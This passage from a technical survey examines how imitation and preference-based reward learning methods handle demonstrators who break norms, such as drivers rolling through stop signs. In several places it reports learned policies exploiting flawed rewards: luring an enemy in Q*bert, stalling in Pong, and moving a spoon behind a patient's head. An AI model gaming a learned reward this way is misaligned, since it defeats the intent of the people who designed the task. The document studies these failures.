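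More drives can narrow the range. If a fourth drive makes 12 units of progress with one violation and the ranker puts it below A, the penalty for a violation must be more than 2. The useful comparisons are between a drive that obeys the rule and one that makes more progress by breaking it. Someone who treats the rule as a strict limit would instead have ranked C above B, which implies a penalty above 3 but sets no upper bound. Training would still produce a finite penalty, so the car would break the rule for a large enough gain in progress.

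### Results in games and simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game they recorded 12 demonstrations by programs at different stages of training, ranked them by score, and hid the score from the learning system. Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, so for most games they cut the recordings into short clips and compared 6,000 pairs of clips, giving each clip the rank of the recording it came from.

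The trained policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In *Breakout* it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. A cloning method scored below the average demonstration in every game. These scores come from the best of three training runs for each game, so a typical run may do worse.

The policies didn't always succeed as hoped. In *Pong*, the learned reward favored long games with no clear winner. In *Q\*bert*, the policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. Extrapolating beyond the demonstrations can produce behavior that the ranker never judged. Such behavior is harmless in a game, but elsewhere a norm may forbid it.

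Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices in five games, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human in three of them. It failed in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where players must balance several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Driving somewhere quickly while obeying the rules requires a similar balance.

Another experiment replaced the ranks with dates, on the assumption that a learner's later attempts are better. With the nine worst demonstrations of a simulated running robot, ordering by date worked about as well as ordering by true score. However, dates may be misleading for norms, because a new driver who stops fully at stop signs in the first month and rolls through them by the sixth has become faster but less obedient.

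### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and old recordings are usually unranked. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which creates its own rankings. It clones the demonstrators' policy and runs the clone many times, replacing a varying share ε of its actions with random ones. It then ranks the runs from least to most noisy and uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranking. Whatever is more common in the noisier runs tends to get a lower reward.

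D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine games and robot tasks. Brown and colleagues also proved that a learned policy will outperform the demonstrators if their shortfall from the best possible result exceeds a bound that depends on the errors in the learned reward and policy. But this guarantee concerns total reward, so a policy can outperform a demonstrator while breaking more rules. For example, if the true penalty for a violation is 1.5, drive B has a higher total than drive C despite its two violations.

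The method depends on noise making behavior worse. The supporting proof assumes that the clone has the same probability q of choosing the right action in every situation. With k possible actions, the probability of a wrong action is then

$$p(\varepsilon) = (1-q)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

This increases with ε only if q exceeds 1/k, so the clone has to do better than chance. A skilled, deliberate rule-breaker does much better than chance overall but worse than chance in situations where the norm applies.

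A driver might steer well but always roll through stop signs on empty roads. If the only options at the sign are stopping and rolling, then k = 2 and q = 0. The clone breaks the rule every time without noise, 75% of the time when ε is 0.5, and 50% of the time when it acts at random. Adding noise therefore makes the clone stop more often, even as its steering gets much worse. The group of ten drivers would cause the same problem, since together they stop only 30% of the time.

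Suppose the route has two stop signs. Runs without noise average 10 units of progress and 2 violations, half-random runs average 4 and 1.5, and fully random runs average 0 and 1. D-REX's ranking of these runs fits any penalty per violation below 8, including zero. It also fits a bonus for violations, which even lowers the pairwise loss, because the higher-ranked runs contain more violations and a bonus widens their lead. The published tests don't cover this case, because their demonstrators were programs partly trained on the true reward, which failed for lack of skill and had no competing interest.

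Chen and colleagues criticized D-REX for a different reason. Its loss uses only the order of the noise levels, so if three runs had 0%, 1% and 100% noise, the middle run would get the same reward as if it had 50% noise. They found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and that the curve differs from task to task. Their method estimates an initial reward by inverse reinforcement learning, uses it to score the noisy runs, fits an S-curve to the scores, and trains the final reward to match the curve. For a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation between learned and true reward was 0.97, compared with 0.62 for D-REX. But the initial reward comes from the same demonstrations, so a deliberate violation would look desirable before any noise was added.

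Random noise also doesn't produce the worst possible behavior. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that a policy that moves backward gets a lower reward than the noisy runs, and explores more systematic ways to worsen performance. An analyst who knew the norm could add violations in the same way, but would then be supplying the norm rather than learning it from the demonstrations.

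### A hundred grid worlds

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, by Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), directly measures how useful a ranking can be. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses the pairwise formula to infer how probable each possible reward function is, instead of choosing one. They generated 100 random six-by-six grids, with four features scattered over the squares and a hidden reward that gave each feature a weight. The demonstrations were random walks of up to 20 steps, ranked by the hidden reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also received suboptimal walks but did not use the ranks.

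The table shows the average loss, meaning how far the resulting policy fell short of the best possible one:

| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX, with ranks | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, without ranks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |

More data greatly helped the method that used ranks but barely helped the other. A version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that accepts "good" and "bad" labels did better, with a loss between 0.843 and 2.111 for 20 demonstrations, depending on how many were labelled. When the demonstrations were optimal, the ordinary version reached a loss of 0.006 with 30 demonstrations, without needing ranks.

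The gap is large partly because the unranked method was poorly suited to the data. Brown and colleagues set β to 50, which treats every step as a nearly perfect choice, although the walkers moved at random. A lower β would have made the method's wrong conclusions less certain, but random walks reveal nothing about a goal unless someone ranks them. Bayesian REX was given ranks without any mistakes, and both methods were given the four features in advance. Learning a norm under the same conditions would require a judge who makes no mistakes and a list of features that already includes the violation. Random walks also visit many combinations of squares, whereas drivers who all roll through the same stop signs provide few comparisons that isolate the violation.

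### Who ranks, and by what standard

In nearly all of these tests, the ranks came from the hidden score. In the main exception, Brown and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Atari recordings, described the aim of the game, and asked which player did better. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer, which was correct for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game.

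T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In the racing game *Enduro*, where 59% of the pairs were correct, the policy scored close to zero, compared with 587 when the ranks were correct. But 63% was enough to beat the best demonstration in *Beam Rider*, so the share of correct pairs doesn't determine the result by itself.

In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighboring demonstrations in the ranking. T-REX tolerated having about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Systematic errors can do far more harm at the same rate. Suppose that, of 100 pairs of drives, 85 differ only in progress and 15 differ only in violations. A ranker who always prefers more progress and always prefers the violator gets all 85 progress pairs right but all 15 violation pairs wrong, so the learned reward would favor violations.

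Such a ranker need not be malicious. If the ten drivers from the stop sign ranked each other's drives, seven of them might consider a full stop on an empty road pedantic, and their view would win a majority vote. The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. People may weigh speed against the rule and put B above C if asked which drive was better, but they would put C above B if asked which drive broke fewer rules.

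### Accurate comparisons, wrong rewards

Even perfect rankings can teach the wrong reward if something else varies with quality. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions the game *CoinRun*, where the coin was always on the right during training, so programs could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward on 52,326 comparisons based on the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

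| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so few examples distinguished the distance between them from the signed difference in their positions. The learned reward mistakenly relied on the signed difference, and the robot scored higher by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Such mistakes matter when a policy is trained on the reward, because training favors whatever behavior scores highest, even if it leads to situations unlike any in the comparisons.

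The policies got worse when Tien and colleagues added several kinds of error to the comparisons, including flipping 10% of the answers at random, yet accuracy on new pairs stayed high. T-REX's tolerance for 15% wrong pairs may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

Leaving the food out of the reward model's observations also reduced feeding success, from 97% to 4%, even though a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. A driving dataset that leaves out stop signs would similarly hide the norm of stopping at them, however well someone ranked the drives.

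Bayesian REX can sometimes detect a wrong reward because it keeps many possible rewards and can check whether they agree. In *Beam Rider*, a policy that did nothing had a higher predicted score than four policies that played. But its score varied so much across the possible rewards that its fifth-percentile score was far below those of the other four. In *Breakout*, Brown and colleagues corrected a similar error by adding two ranked runs, one of which did nothing. The same check had also rated an excellent *Breakout* policy as high-risk because it played unlike any of the demonstrators.

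Another test used recordings of a person playing *Enduro* in four ways, one of which was to ram as many cars as possible. Bayesian REX correctly rated the ramming lowest. But ramming scored no points, so the test can't show whether the learned reward would also penalize ramming that helped the driver win.

### Ranking good and bad moments

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that learns from good demonstrations, bad demonstrations, rankings within each group, and comparisons of the system's own attempts. It normally ranks good demonstrations above those attempts and bad ones below them. Given good demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD outperformed two other methods in all four simulated tasks. No combination of feedback was best in every task. The feedback was again generated from the true reward.

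LEOPARD's treatment of bad demonstrations could be a problem when the demonstrator is skilled but breaks a rule. If someone labels a fast drive with one violation as bad, the method ranks it below the system's own early attempts, which may include crashes. The learned reward might then penalize good driving along with the violation.

Theory does not yet guarantee that ranking methods fully recover the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that these methods have a known sufficient condition for outperforming flawed demonstrators, but treats recovering a correct reward from flawed demonstrations alone as a separate question.

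*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) argues that judging whole demonstrations is too coarse because one demonstration can contain both good and bad decisions. A drive may be excellent except for two seconds at a stop sign, and a single rank doesn't identify those two seconds.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the pairwise loss to moments within a demonstration in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. They used recordings of people controlling a robot arm and marked when a person began to correct a mistake, such as a poor grip. Their model, ReTVL, learns to give the moments around the correction a lower value than those before and after. In new recordings, it rated the situation before a mistake above the mistake 74% of the time, compared with 9% to 33% for three models that estimate progress. Replacing the comparisons with fixed penalties around each mistake reduced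 ReTVL's figure to 49%.

ReTVL's values also improved the robot's behavior. Across four real tasks, with 20 trials each, ordinary behavior cloning succeeded 41% of the time on average. When cloning gave more weight to the parts of demonstrations where value rose, it succeeded 80% of the time with ReTVL's values and 63% with a progress-based model's values.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some corrections, such as unsuccessful ones, may not follow the assumed fall and rise in value. Deliberate violations pose a more basic problem because people often don't correct them. Unlike someone who drops a block and picks it up again, a driver who rolls through a stop sign to save time keeps going.

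## Tests of weighting and filtering demonstrators

Instead of ranking demonstrations, an analyst can decide how much each one should count. In behavior cloning, this takes a small change to the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If every weight w is 1, weighted cloning is the same as ordinary cloning. A weight of 0 removes a situation-action pair from the data, so filtering is weighting with only the values 0 and 1. With the right weights, any number of drivers in the demonstrations could roll through a stop sign without affecting the trained policy. The weights can come from people who rate a few demonstrations, from comparison with a small trusted set, or from patterns in the unlabeled data.

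### Confidence labels on a few demonstrations

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) presents two methods based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrators' situation-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns more reward for pairs that resemble the demonstrators'. Ordinary GAIL therefore copies bad demonstrations along with good ones.

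Wu and colleagues add a confidence label r(x), the probability that pair x came from the optimal policy. If p(x) is the frequency of x in the data and α is the overall share of optimal pairs, Bayes' rule gives the frequency of x under the optimal policy:

$$p_{\text{opt}}(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\,p(x)$$

Weighting each pair by r/α makes a mixed dataset resemble an optimal one. If drivers stop at a stop sign 30% of the time and roll through it otherwise, and stops have a confidence r of 1 while rolls have 0, each stop gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and each roll gets 0.

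The first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict confidence for the unlabeled pairs, then runs GAIL with the resulting weights. The second, IC-GAIL, skips the prediction step. It mixes the learner's behavior with the non-optimal behavior identified from the labels, in proportions α and 1 − α, and trains the learner until the mixture matches the whole dataset. Since the non-optimal part is the same in both the mixture and the dataset, the learner's part must then match the optimal policy.

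In tests on simulated robots, a third of the data came from an optimal policy and the rest from two half-trained ones. When 20% of the pairs were labeled, both methods clearly outperformed GAIL without labels, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. Training on only the labeled pairs worked less well, so the unlabeled pairs also helped.

However, the labels came from a classifier trained on the demonstration data, which stood in for human judges. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) later tested both methods using the demonstrators' normalized true reward as the confidence. Wu and colleagues found that adding random noise to the labels did little harm. But a judge who considers rolling stops normal would always err in the same direction. Wu and colleagues also argue that judges don't have to be skilled performers, since basketball fans can recognize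 good play. Similarly, a pedestrian who can't drive may know the rule about stop signs.

### Comparing the rest with a trusted set

An analyst can also supply a few demonstrations known to be good and train a discriminator to tell them from the rest. State-action pairs that resemble those in the trusted set then get high weights. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that these weights become unreliable when the trusted set is small.

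*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate how much each training pair reduces the error on trusted demonstrations. Averaging a pair's influence over the whole trusted set gave noisy scores, so the method scores each pair by its largest influence on any single trusted pair. It then combines these scores within each demonstration and selects whole demonstrations.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that a single weight can't show what went wrong. Their labels describe in words how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct it. They train a language model to produce these labels, and penalize the policy when its action makes the expert's label less likely. This method outperformed earlier imitation methods on simulated tasks, including parking a car.

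An analyst could use such labels to record that a drive was good except for the stop sign. But Yang and colleagues generated theirs with a program that measures features such as the distance to an object, so the analyst would have to write the stop-sign rule into the program.

A trusted set also has to include situations where following the norm is against the demonstrator's interest. If it contains only busy intersections, where nearly everyone stops, it provides no evidence about how to behave at empty intersections. It may also be hard to find people who are both skilled and law-abiding. *DexDICE* (2026) can use separate experts for safety and performance, along with unlabeled demonstrations.

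### Estimating expertise without labels

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need to know only who produced each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, assumes that everyone tries to follow one shared policy π but that some people do so more reliably. For a choice among |A| actions, person i's policy is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

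A person with expertise ρ, a number between 0 and 1, follows the shared policy with probability ρ and otherwise chooses at random. For example, if the shared policy is always to stop and the only alternative is rolling, a driver with an expertise of 0.8 stops 90% of the time, 80% by following the policy and 10% by chance.

Expertise can vary by situation:

$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big)$$

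Here f(s) describes how much each of several unobserved skills matters in situation s, ω describes how good person i is at each skill, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. When actions are continuous, such as a robot arm's movements, lower expertise means that the person's actions are spread more widely around the shared policy's actions.

The program estimates the shared policy, the relevance of each skill and each person's abilities together. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the total log-likelihood of the recorded actions. People whose actions fit the current policy get higher expertise estimates, and their actions then influence the policy more. In simulated tests, Beliaev and colleagues ran this procedure from 20 starting points and kept the best fit. If everyone's expertise is 1, the method is the same as behavior cloning.

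ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%. One test used demonstrations from six people of varying skill, who controlled a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their data, ILEED's policies succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. With all six people's data included, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. In chess endgames, ILEED's estimates of expertise rose with the players' ratings, but only from 0.921 for the lowest-rated fifth to 0.933 for the highest.

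ILEED can even learn from one good demonstrator among ten. In a simulated obstacle course where the other nine acted almost entirely at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, while cloning scored 0.18. Part of this lead has a cause other than the random demonstrators, since ILEED also led by 0.94 to 0.63 when all ten were competent. The nine didn't outweigh the good demonstrator because random behavior fits any shared policy equally well. This explanation doesn't apply to demonstrators who all make the same mistake.

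### Why the majority wins at the stop sign

Suppose the ten drivers from the earlier example each pass the empty stop sign n times. Seven always roll through and three always stop. If rolling is the shared policy, the seven have an expertise of 1 and their actions have a probability of 1, which adds nothing to the log-likelihood. The three lawful drivers fit best with an expertise of 0, which gives each stop a probability of one half. If stopping is the shared policy, the roles are reversed:

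$$\log L_{\text{roll}} = -3n\ln 2 \qquad\qquad \log L_{\text{stop}} = -7n\ln 2$$

ILEED therefore learns to roll and assigns the three lawful drivers low expertise. With ten passes per driver, the data are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times more probable under rolling than under stopping. The resulting policy is worse than ordinary cloning, which would stop 30% of the time.

In three of their four experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each person a single expertise level for all situations. This changes the result if each pass also involves, for example, nine other two-way choices that all ten drivers make identically. Rating the lawful drivers as inexpert would make those nine choices improbable, so the best fit rates everyone as fully expert. The shared policy then rolls 70% of the time, and ILEED reduces to behavior cloning.

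*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in methods that estimate confidence. When suboptimal demonstrations are the most common kind, the confidence estimates tend to shift in their favor.

No algorithm can solve this problem from the recordings alone, because they would look the same if local custom allowed rolling and the three drivers were just timid. Any such algorithm must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

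### What a few trusted labels change

Suppose an analyst knows that one of the lawful drivers is trustworthy and fixes that driver's expertise at 1. This isn't enough to recover the lawful policy. The shared policy can be probabilistic, and the best fit is now a policy of rolling 87.5% of the time. This is a compromise between the seven rollers and the one trusted driver, and the fit treats the other two lawful drivers as random.

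Trusting two lawful drivers is enough to make always stopping the best-fitting shared policy, with a log-likelihood of −4.85n compared with −5.46n for the best policy that mostly rolls. Labeling violators is less efficient, because the analyst would have to fix the expertise of five of the seven at 0 to get the same result.

Labels on actions can work faster than labels on people. With confidence labels on one full stop and one rolling stop, a classifier could correctly weight every other pass at that stop sign. Its accuracy at other intersections would depend on which features it used. Both kinds of label have to come from someone who knows the norm.

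### When people pursue slightly different goals

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for people who consistently want the wrong thing. Their method, IRLEED, infers a shared reward function r and gives each person a bias ε and a precision β:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{r+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

IRLEED uses the noisy-choice formula with action values Q based on the person's own reward, r + ε. Low precision makes choices more random, much like low expertise in ILEED. The bias ε can represent a driver who always undervalues stopping, which ILEED can't do. IRLEED also accounts for how actions affect later situations.

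In a simulated grid world, IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than inverse reinforcement learning without parameters for each demonstrator. In the game *Lunar Lander*, its policy learned from imprecise and biased demonstrators without practicing in the game, and scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.84 times for ILEED's policy. But the grid-world biases were independent and averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators, which a shared desire to save time would not do.

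Suppose seven drivers at the stop sign value rolling above stopping by an amount d, and three value stopping above rolling by the same amount. Any shared reward can fit their behavior, because each driver's personal bias can make up the difference. Beliaev and Pedarsani recognize that the program could learn a shared reward of zero and attribute everything to personal biases, so they penalize large biases. If the penalty is on the squared biases and each driver's total reward stays the same, the shared reward becomes the average of those totals, which favors rolling by (7d − 3d)/10, or 0.4d.

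IRLEED can therefore describe the situation correctly, with a norm of stopping and seven biased drivers, but the data don't support that description over others. Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward.

### Tolerating a bounded share of corruption

Robust statistics offers guarantees that hold even if an adversary chooses the bad data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, consider an adversary who can arbitrarily change a share ε < 1/2 of the situation-action pairs.

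Robust Behavior Cloning repeatedly divides the data into small random batches. It compares the average losses of two competing policies on each batch, then updates both policies using only the batch with the median difference. Each batch contains at most 1/(3ε) pairs, so corrupted pairs affect no more than a third of the batches, and extreme values in those batches can't move the median far.

With high probability, the learned policy satisfies

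$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\big\lVert \hat\pi(\cdot\mid s) - \pi_E(\cdot\mid s) \big\rVert_{TV}^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau\right)$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's. On the right, N is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ sets the allowed probability of failure. The first term shrinks with more data. The second, τ, is the final value of the training objective and includes an error proportional to ε that more data doesn't remove.

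The batch rule is stricter than the definition of corruption. A batch must contain at least one pair, so the rule can't be met if ε is more than a third. At 20% corruption, every batch contains just one pair.

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning on four simulated robots, with 60,000 state-action pairs for each. They replaced up to 20% of the actions with random or extreme ones. On this corrupted data, Robust Behavior Cloning performed almost as well as ordinary cloning did on clean data, while ordinary cloning failed badly. The theory also covers deliberate corruption, but these tests didn't include it.

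*Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for contaminated logs of AI agents. Its error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of corrupted data blocks. The bound is 1.25 times its clean-data value at 10% corruption and 5 times at 40%, and it grows without limit as corruption approaches one half.

A limit on the overall share of bad data gives little protection when violations are concentrated in one kind of situation. Suppose empty stop signs make up 5% of the recorded situations and drivers roll through 70% of them. Only 3.5% of the data are violations, far below either limit. Yet a policy that drives perfectly elsewhere and rolls through every empty stop sign has an average squared error of only 0.05, which a bound on average error can allow.

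### Learning when most data are bad

In *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues test the LEOS-IL method on mostly bad data. The method relies on some demonstrators behaving well more often than others. If Ann acts well 90% of the time, Bob does so 10% of the time, and both provide the same amount of data, then nine out of ten good actions come from Ann. Predicting who produced an action therefore helps to predict whether it was good.

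Since nobody knows how reliable Ann and Bob are, the program starts with random guesses. It trains a model to score actions, estimates each person's expertise as the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeats. If the estimates end up almost equal, it starts again.

This procedure can separate two kinds of behavior without identifying which is good. An expert therefore checks the labels on five actions, and the program reverses all the labels if most of those five are wrong. Checking only one action worked about as well. The learner then practices in the simulator, using the scores as its reward, while the program keeps refining the scoring model.

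Pan and colleagues used four simulated robots, with six demonstrators for each and 5,000 situation-action pairs per demonstrator. The good pairs came from a fully trained policy and the bad ones from an early stage of its training. In the harder of two tests, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's pairs were good. The table shows the average reward:

| Robot | Behavior cloning | ILEED | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
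|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

Two other methods for imperfect demonstrations also did much worse than LEOS-IL. Behavior cloning and ILEED were at a disadvantage because they didn't practice in the simulator, but GAIL did practice and still failed when it used all the data. The results show that a minority of good demonstrators can be enough if demonstrators differ in reliability and someone identifies which behavior is good.

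LEOS-IL can also fail if the analyst overestimates the share of good data. Pan and colleagues set this share to its true value, which was 10% of pairs in the harder test. For the Ant robot, lowering the setting to 5% barely changed the reward, but raising it to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757. An analyst with traffic recordings wouldn't know the true share, so a low guess would be safer.

The bad demonstrations came from a partly trained policy, so they were clumsy rather than random or purposeful. All six demonstrators also shared the same good policy and the same bad one. Real drivers differ in both skill and obedience, so the program might separate smooth from jerky driving instead of lawful from unlawful. An expert who checked a few ordinary moments could then confirm the labels without seeing whether the drivers obeyed stop signs.

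### Keeping the good parts of bad demonstrations

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, May 2026) removes individual steps from a demonstration rather than discarding all of it. GiB first identifies demonstrations whose actions, path or final situation differ from those of the majority. It then uses the remaining demonstrations to model what each step normally looks like, and removes the steps that deviate most. The analyst chooses how many steps to remove.

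Five people without technical backgrounds, aged 31 to 61, controlled a simulated robot arm. Sojib and colleagues didn't ask them to make mistakes, so their errors were natural and clumsy. For each of four tasks, the researchers combined 20 or 30 of these demonstrations with 30 or 40 from an expert. They then trained the same type of policy on data from different filters:

| Data used for training | Average success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
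|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 65% | 15% |
| Only those known to be good | 71% | 15% |
| BED, which removes whole demonstrations | 71% | 45% |
| DemInf, another quality filter | 69% | 40% |
| GiB | 73% | 70% |

In the real task, a robot had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it. Two of the researchers gave the bad demonstrations, deliberately imitating common mistakes. GiB's lead was large, but removing every known bad demonstration worked no better than removing none, and BED's imperfect filter did much better than both. Each result came from only 20 or 40 trials, so some of these differences may be due to chance or variation in training rather than the quality of the filters.

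GiB explicitly assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and Sojib and colleagues warn that it will probably learn undesirable behavior if they don't. If the ten drivers each pass the stop sign ten times and an analyst sets a filter of this kind to remove the 30 most unusual passes, it would remove the 30 lawful stops.

### Filters that measure something else

Several recent filters measure how smoothly a demonstrator moves. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) scores demonstrations by analyzing the frequencies in their motion. *Learning from the Best* (2026) uses a smoothness measure from rehabilitation science and reports a 16% higher success rate on one task after keeping only 50 of 300 demonstrations. These filters target clumsiness and could favor some violations, since a driver who rolls through a stop sign may move more smoothly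 than one who stops.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) finds that choosing demonstrations by intuitive quality measures sometimes works worse than choosing them at random. Its method instead ranks demonstrations by their estimated influence on the trained robot's performance. This helps with norms only if the performance score penalizes violations. Otherwise, a demonstration with a violation that saves time may rank highly.

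Even for ordinary skills, the benefits of filtering are uncertain. *CuraEval* (2026) compared filters on robot data from people of mixed skill. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found no filtered dataset that was better than the full dataset. One apparent benefit reversed when the evaluation procedure changed.

Tests with purposeful bad demonstrations are rarer. In one dataset from *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026), 30 of 130 demonstrations consistently carry an object toward the wrong release point, and in another, 80 of 286 push an object toward a mirrored goal. These resemble deliberate violations more closely than random actions do. But the bad demonstrations are a minority in both datasets, and the tests concern removing the influence of demonstrations that someone has already identified as bad. An analyst with recordings of drivers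 would have to identify the violations first.

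## Tests of inferring rules from demonstrators who break them

An analyst can leave violations in the data instead of filtering them out before training, then infer the rule from the behavior as a whole and give it to a system as a constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does this using the rewards that people pass up. For example, if a shortcut would save time but hardly anyone takes it, something probably forbids it.

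The analyst has to assume the reward is known, because many combinations of reward and constraint produce the same behavior. A program then looks for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains why the demonstrators got less reward than they could have. If the set didn't have to be small, the best explanation would be that everything the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden.

### How one violation erases a rule

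Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this idea as a likelihood. If R(τ) is the known total reward of a demonstration τ and C is a set of prohibitions, then

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau' \text{ allowed by } C} \exp(\beta R(\tau'))} \;\text{ if } C \text{ allows } \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

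This model, also called the maximum-entropy model, applies the noisy-choice formula to whole demonstrations and excludes the forbidden ones. Forbidding a tempting option shrinks the denominator, so every option still allowed becomes more probable. The best set of prohibitions therefore rules out the most tempting behavior without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose that rolling through a stop sign is worth 2 more than stopping, and β = 1. Without a rule, each driver would stop only 12% of the time, so the probability that ten drivers all stop would be about 6 in 10 billion. With a rule that forbids rolling, that probability is 1. But if even one of the ten rolls through, the likelihood of the whole dataset under the rule is zero, because it is a product that includes the zero probability of that action. Any explanation that allows rolling then has a higher likelihood, even if it fits the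 other data poorly.

Scobee and Sastry's program adds prohibitions one at a time, each covering a single place, action or feature. At each step it adds the one that rules out the most probability, and it stops when another would barely improve the fit. Scobee and Sastry proved that the resulting set always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

In a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the program correctly identified forbidden places, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Data of this kind can't reveal a rule that demonstrators have no reason to break, and here the goal was to the right.

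Scobee and Sastry also analyzed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. To find out what the volunteers wanted, the researchers used recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program then found the obstacle, but it also wrongly marked three other spots as forbidden. The equivalent for a social norm would be a record of how people behaved before they had the norm, which is rarely available.

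Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a rule only if every demonstration obeys it, and they suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

### Allowing for a violation rate

A simple repair is to let the rule have exceptions. Suppose that people face the same two-way choice 100 times, and 5 of their choices break a suspected rule. If the rule has a violation rate of ε, the log-likelihood is

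$$\log L = 5\ln \varepsilon + 95 \ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

The log-likelihood under the rule is highest at a violation rate of ε = 0.05, where it is about −19.9. If there is no rule and both options are equally likely, the log-likelihood is 100 ln(1/2), or about −69.3. The data are therefore about 3 × 10²¹ times more probable under the rule, despite the five violations.

Setting the violation rate ε to 5% after seeing the data gives the rule an unfair advantage. An analyst can avoid this by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in advance and averaging over them. The rule's log-likelihood is then −22.8, still far higher than the alternative's.

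Even odds are a fair comparison only if the two options would be equally attractive without a rule. If people would choose the forbidden option only 5% of the time anyway, five violations in 100 choices are no evidence of a rule. If the forbidden option is very tempting, the evidence for a rule is much stronger:

| Explanation | Log-likelihood, 5 violations in 100 | Log-likelihood, 70 violations in 100 |
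|---|---|---|
| A rule with the observed violation rate | −19.9 | −61.1 |
| No rule, even odds | −69.3 | −69.3 |
| No rule, and people choose the tempting option 95% of the time | −284.9 | −93.5 |

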